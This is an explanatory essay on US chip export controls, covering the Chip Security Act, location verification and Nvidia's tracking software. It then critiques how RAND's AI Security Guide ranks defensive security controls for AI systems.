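Congress has focused on locating chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered the same two classes, 3A090 and 4A090, and would have required exporters to add "chip security mechanisms" to these products before shipping them.

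Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), exporters could comply without any new hardware. The methods it listed were regular audits at the buyer's premises, certifications by a US-headquartered company that its chips were all accounted for, and location checks using a trusted server. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods.

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a query that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. If the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

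d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond, for example, puts the chip within 150 kilometres. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from southern Malaysia.

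The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. Its central provision would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). That wording favours audits and location checks over offline licensing and fixed sets, because the latter two have no working prototypes. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

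An amendment Huizenga (2026) submitted for the House defence bill in June would have had the department first assess possible mechanisms and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on China's access to chips. Beijing objected, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

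By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three measures in the defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Nvidia had already acted on its own, saying on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. Nvidia said the requirement would help with "possible smuggling and diversion", in a statement quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software uses data from servers and communication delays to assess whether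 chips are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also announced a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board.

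Huang's position has also changed. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed this, citing vendors who openly sold controlled chips in Shenzhen. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

However, tracking a chip does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre abroad while every chip stays at its approved address. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule covers third-party data centres abroad. A data centre now needs a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than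 12 million points on the department's measure of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Enforcing this legal requirement depends on data centres knowing and reporting their customers. Offline licensing could add a technical sanction, because the issuer could stop renewing the chip licences of a data centre that broke the rule.

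These measures include little of the exchange that the bureau raised in 2023, in which chips with built-in limits would face lighter controls. The Chip Security Act would add a condition to exports that the government already allows. One of its companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

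## Choosing safeguards for AI systems

Unlike the limits built into exported chips, most safeguards for AI systems protect the owner from outsiders and from careless or disloyal staff. On 12 February 2026 RAND published a guide to choosing these safeguards, the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*. Hodgson and colleagues, including Puri, wrote it for developers, security experts and policy professionals. It covers all types of AI systems, from design through to daily operation. It is not meant to replace compliance frameworks, legal advice or expert consultation.

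The guide is a set of web pages listing security controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that reduce a security risk. An accompanying online tool recommends controls based on the user's answers.

Much of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as encrypting files and limiting who can log in. AI systems need further safeguards because they learn their behaviour from data, so an attacker can change that behaviour without touching any code. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) describes six kinds of attack. An attacker may manipulate a model's input, for example with text that overrides a chatbot's instructions or a printed patch that confuses a vision system. An attacker may also poison the training data or tamper with the model itself. The other three are forms of theft: inferring sensitive information from a model's outputs (model inversion), extracting data the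 model has memorised, and copying the model.

### A baseline and four stages

The procedure starts with controls the team thinks every system must have. At the design stage, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* covers algorithms, computing equipment, data and people. Some controls would suit any office, such as a second login check for cloud data and training staff to recognise attempts to trick them. Others are much more demanding, and owners who keep computing equipment on their own premises should have guards, badge and biometric checks, and camera and entry records kept for 90 days. Access to sensitive data should depend on a person's security clearance, which is routine for a defence contractor but makes little sense for a start-up whose staff have no clearances.

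The user then works through four stages, adding controls specific to each. For example, a hypothetical hospital could apply RAND's controls to a model it is building to read scans. While designing the system, it would use digital signatures to check that nobody had altered the training data or code. During development, it would isolate the computers used for training, watch the model's error rate for anomalies that might indicate poisoned data, and attack the model to find weaknesses. At deployment, it would protect the model weights. Once doctors were using the model, the hospital would monitor their exchanges with it and filter their inputs.

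RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* groups safeguards into 15 families, 11 of which appear at all four stages. The other four appear only at some stages, mostly because of the order of events. Output monitoring and secure deployment processes begin at the develop stage, and runtime monitoring begins at the deploy stage. Decommissioning appears only at the design and operate stages.

Access control shows why the same family of safeguards appears at more than one stage. At the design stage, it determines who can start or change a training run, and at the develop stage, who can enter the training environment. Later it covers who can reach the weights, and finally who can use the model's interface. Different people often manage these controls, and a strict login page does not stop someone from copying the weights from a badly protected server. Still, families as broad as "data governance" would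 appear at every stage of almost any software project. The table shows only whether a family is present, not how much work each stage needs.

### How the team ranked the controls

Few organisations can adopt every control at once, so the team ranked the controls for each stage by how much risk they might reduce. To rank them, it matched each control to threats on lists published by two organisations.

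One is OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, a community that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. The team used three of its top-ten lists, covering machine learning, applications built on large language models, and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs communicate with one another. The other is BIML, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, whose researchers created the taxonomy behind the six kinds of attack above. Dark Reading, a security news site, described BIML as one of several groups trying to bring order to the subject, along with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

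The team then calculated a weighted sum of the threats that each control addresses. In its simplest form, the score of a control is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where w is the weight given to a threat, and a is 1 if the control addresses that threat and 0 if it doesn't.

One control for AI systems used inside an organisation is to let only authorised users access the model's interface. RAND matches this control to five threats in its full tables. Three are API weaknesses: faulty login checks, users reaching data that isn't theirs, and users calling functions reserved for others. The other two are model stealing and "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it should have). Another control, checking the model's outputs for sensitive information, addresses four threats: disclosure of sensitive information, model inversion, extraction of inputs, and membership inference (working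 out whether a particular person's data was in the training set).

The weights in this table are invented. Every threat has a weight of 1 in the first column of scores, and each of the other columns gives one threat a weight of 3.

| Control | Threats addressed | All weights 1 | Disclosure weighted 3 | Model stealing weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the interface | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
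| Check outputs for sensitive information | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With equal weights, restricting access ranks first. A hospital worried about patient records might triple the weight on disclosure, which would put output checks ahead. A company whose main asset is its model might instead triple the weight on theft, which would increase the lead of restricting access.

RAND's lifecycle pages don give the weights the team used or the reasons for them. In the overview of threats, the team rated attacks from low to high for difficulty and consequence. These ratings could be a basis for weights, but the overview doesn't give them numerical values or connect them to the ranking. RAND's description of the online tool doesn't list its questions or explain how the answers affect its advice.

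The weights may have made little difference to the published rankings, because counting the threats each control addresses would produce the same order, apart from ties. For internal systems, RAND puts monitoring and auditing of the model's interface first, followed by strict input validation, firewalls and network segmentation, encryption of data in transit, and regular security assessments. In the full tables, these address 19, 11, 8, 8 and 6 threats respectively. The top five for customer-facing products address 11, 9, 8, 6 and 6. The weights may have settled some of the ties, because two other controls for internal systems also address six threats but are not in the top five.

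RAND matches each of two controls for protecting model weights to four threats, three of which are the same. The fourth threat is model extraction for one control and, for the other, a fault in how an API limits the functions available to users. The control matched to the API fault comes first in the ranking. If the sum alone set the order, the team gave that fault at least as much weight as model extraction, which is surprising in a table about protecting model weights.

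Readers can easily miss this because the ranked tables show only some of the threats. They list three threats beside monitoring, which ranks first, and five beside encryption, which ranks fourth.

The baseline controls also differ from the highest-ranked ones. For internal systems, the baseline includes restricting access to the interface, which is not among the top five controls, and omits strict input validation, which ranks second. An organisation that adopted only the top five would lack several controls that the RAND team considers essential.

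### Where the ranking can mislead

Some threats count more than once because the lists overlap. "Model theft" on OWASP's language-model list, "model stealing" on its machine-learning list and "model extraction" in BIML's taxonomy are nearly the same danger, but a control matched to all three gets credit for each. Careful weighting could correct for these duplicates. The matching is also inconsistent, which weighting would not fix. The team credits interface restriction with preventing model stealing but not model theft. If it were credited with both, it would address six threats and tie with the control in fifth place.

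Overlap between controls is a bigger problem. Of the six controls that RAND ranks for protecting model weights, four involve encryption, and all six address model theft and model stealing. Each is scored as though the owner had adopted none of the others. Two controls that each stop half of all thefts would together stop all of them if they stop different thefts, but only half if they stop the same ones. Their scores add up to the same total either way.

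A rough way to correct for overlap between controls is to choose the top control, cross off the threats it addresses, and rank the rest again. For internal systems with equal weights, monitoring comes first and addresses 19 threats. Input validation then falls from 11 threats to two. Second place goes to a control from outside the original top five, documenting and reviewing every change to the training data, code and configuration, which still addresses six threats, including data poisoning and supply-chain attacks. This method overcorrects, because it assumes that monitoring fully deals with every threat it addresses, but it shows how much the ranking depends on treating each control in isolation.

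A simple weighted sum gives a control the full weight of each threat it addresses, however well it works. Monitoring may reveal an attack under way, but someone still has to stop it, whereas a working access control can keep the attacker out. Input validation also varies in strength. A program can reject a date in the wrong format, but a chatbot has to accept almost any sentence, including one written to mislead it. A better score would multiply each weight by the share of attacks the control is likely to stop, though reliable figures for that share would be hard to find.

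The ranked tables also omit the effort and drawbacks each safeguard involves. For customer-facing products, the team's full list includes limiting the number of requests from each source and replacing the deployed model with a less capable one, each of which addresses three threats. Limiting requests is usually a small software change, while replacing the model could remove the reason customers use the product. Among the controls for data, RAND ranks homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, just below restricting access to that data, although the encryption is usually far slower and harder to adopt.

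Any gaps in the threat lists also carry over to the ranking. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that OWASP's language-model list has limited coverage of the AI lifecycle and of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The RAND team used the list's entry on excessive agency, but one entry can't distinguish between the many ways an agent might go wrong. The guide's labels also come from an edition of the list that OWASP replaced in late 2024.

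The team presents its ranking only as "a starting point for consideration", because organisations face different threats and already have different controls. That is a fair description of a ranking based on a weighted sum, and it partly addresses the criticism about overlap. Users could more easily adapt the ranking if the weights appeared beside it.

The RAND team's *Considerations for High-Risk AI Systems* covers systems that could do serious harm. It defines them by what a model can do and how people use it, adds controls for particular architectures, and sets priorities by a threat's potential consequences. A rare but disastrous attack should therefore count for more than it would in a ranking that largely follows the number of threats.

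### Other RAND work on AI security

RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* includes *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on preventing the theft of a model. Puri was not an author. *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, according to a summary by Irregular, the company run by co-author Dan Lahav. It also defines five levels of security. A 2026 RAND report extends the framework to protecting algorithms.

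The 2024 method focuses on the attacker, while the guide's published rankings are the same for every attacker. A university worried about petty criminals and an AI company worried about a foreign intelligence service would see the same controls in the same order, though the company would need much stronger versions of them. The five levels can help an owner decide how strong the safeguards should be. The guide covers many assets besides model weights and is more useful for finding safeguards an owner has overlooked.

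RAND published a third approach on 30 July 2026, again without Puri as an author. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) started from the parts of a generative AI system rather than from known attacks. They looked for weaknesses in the training data, the step that splits text into units, the layers of the model and the interfaces people use. They found 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. By contrast, monitoring tops the guide's list for internal systems because of 19 threats, 10 of which are API weaknesses that also affect software with no AI in it.
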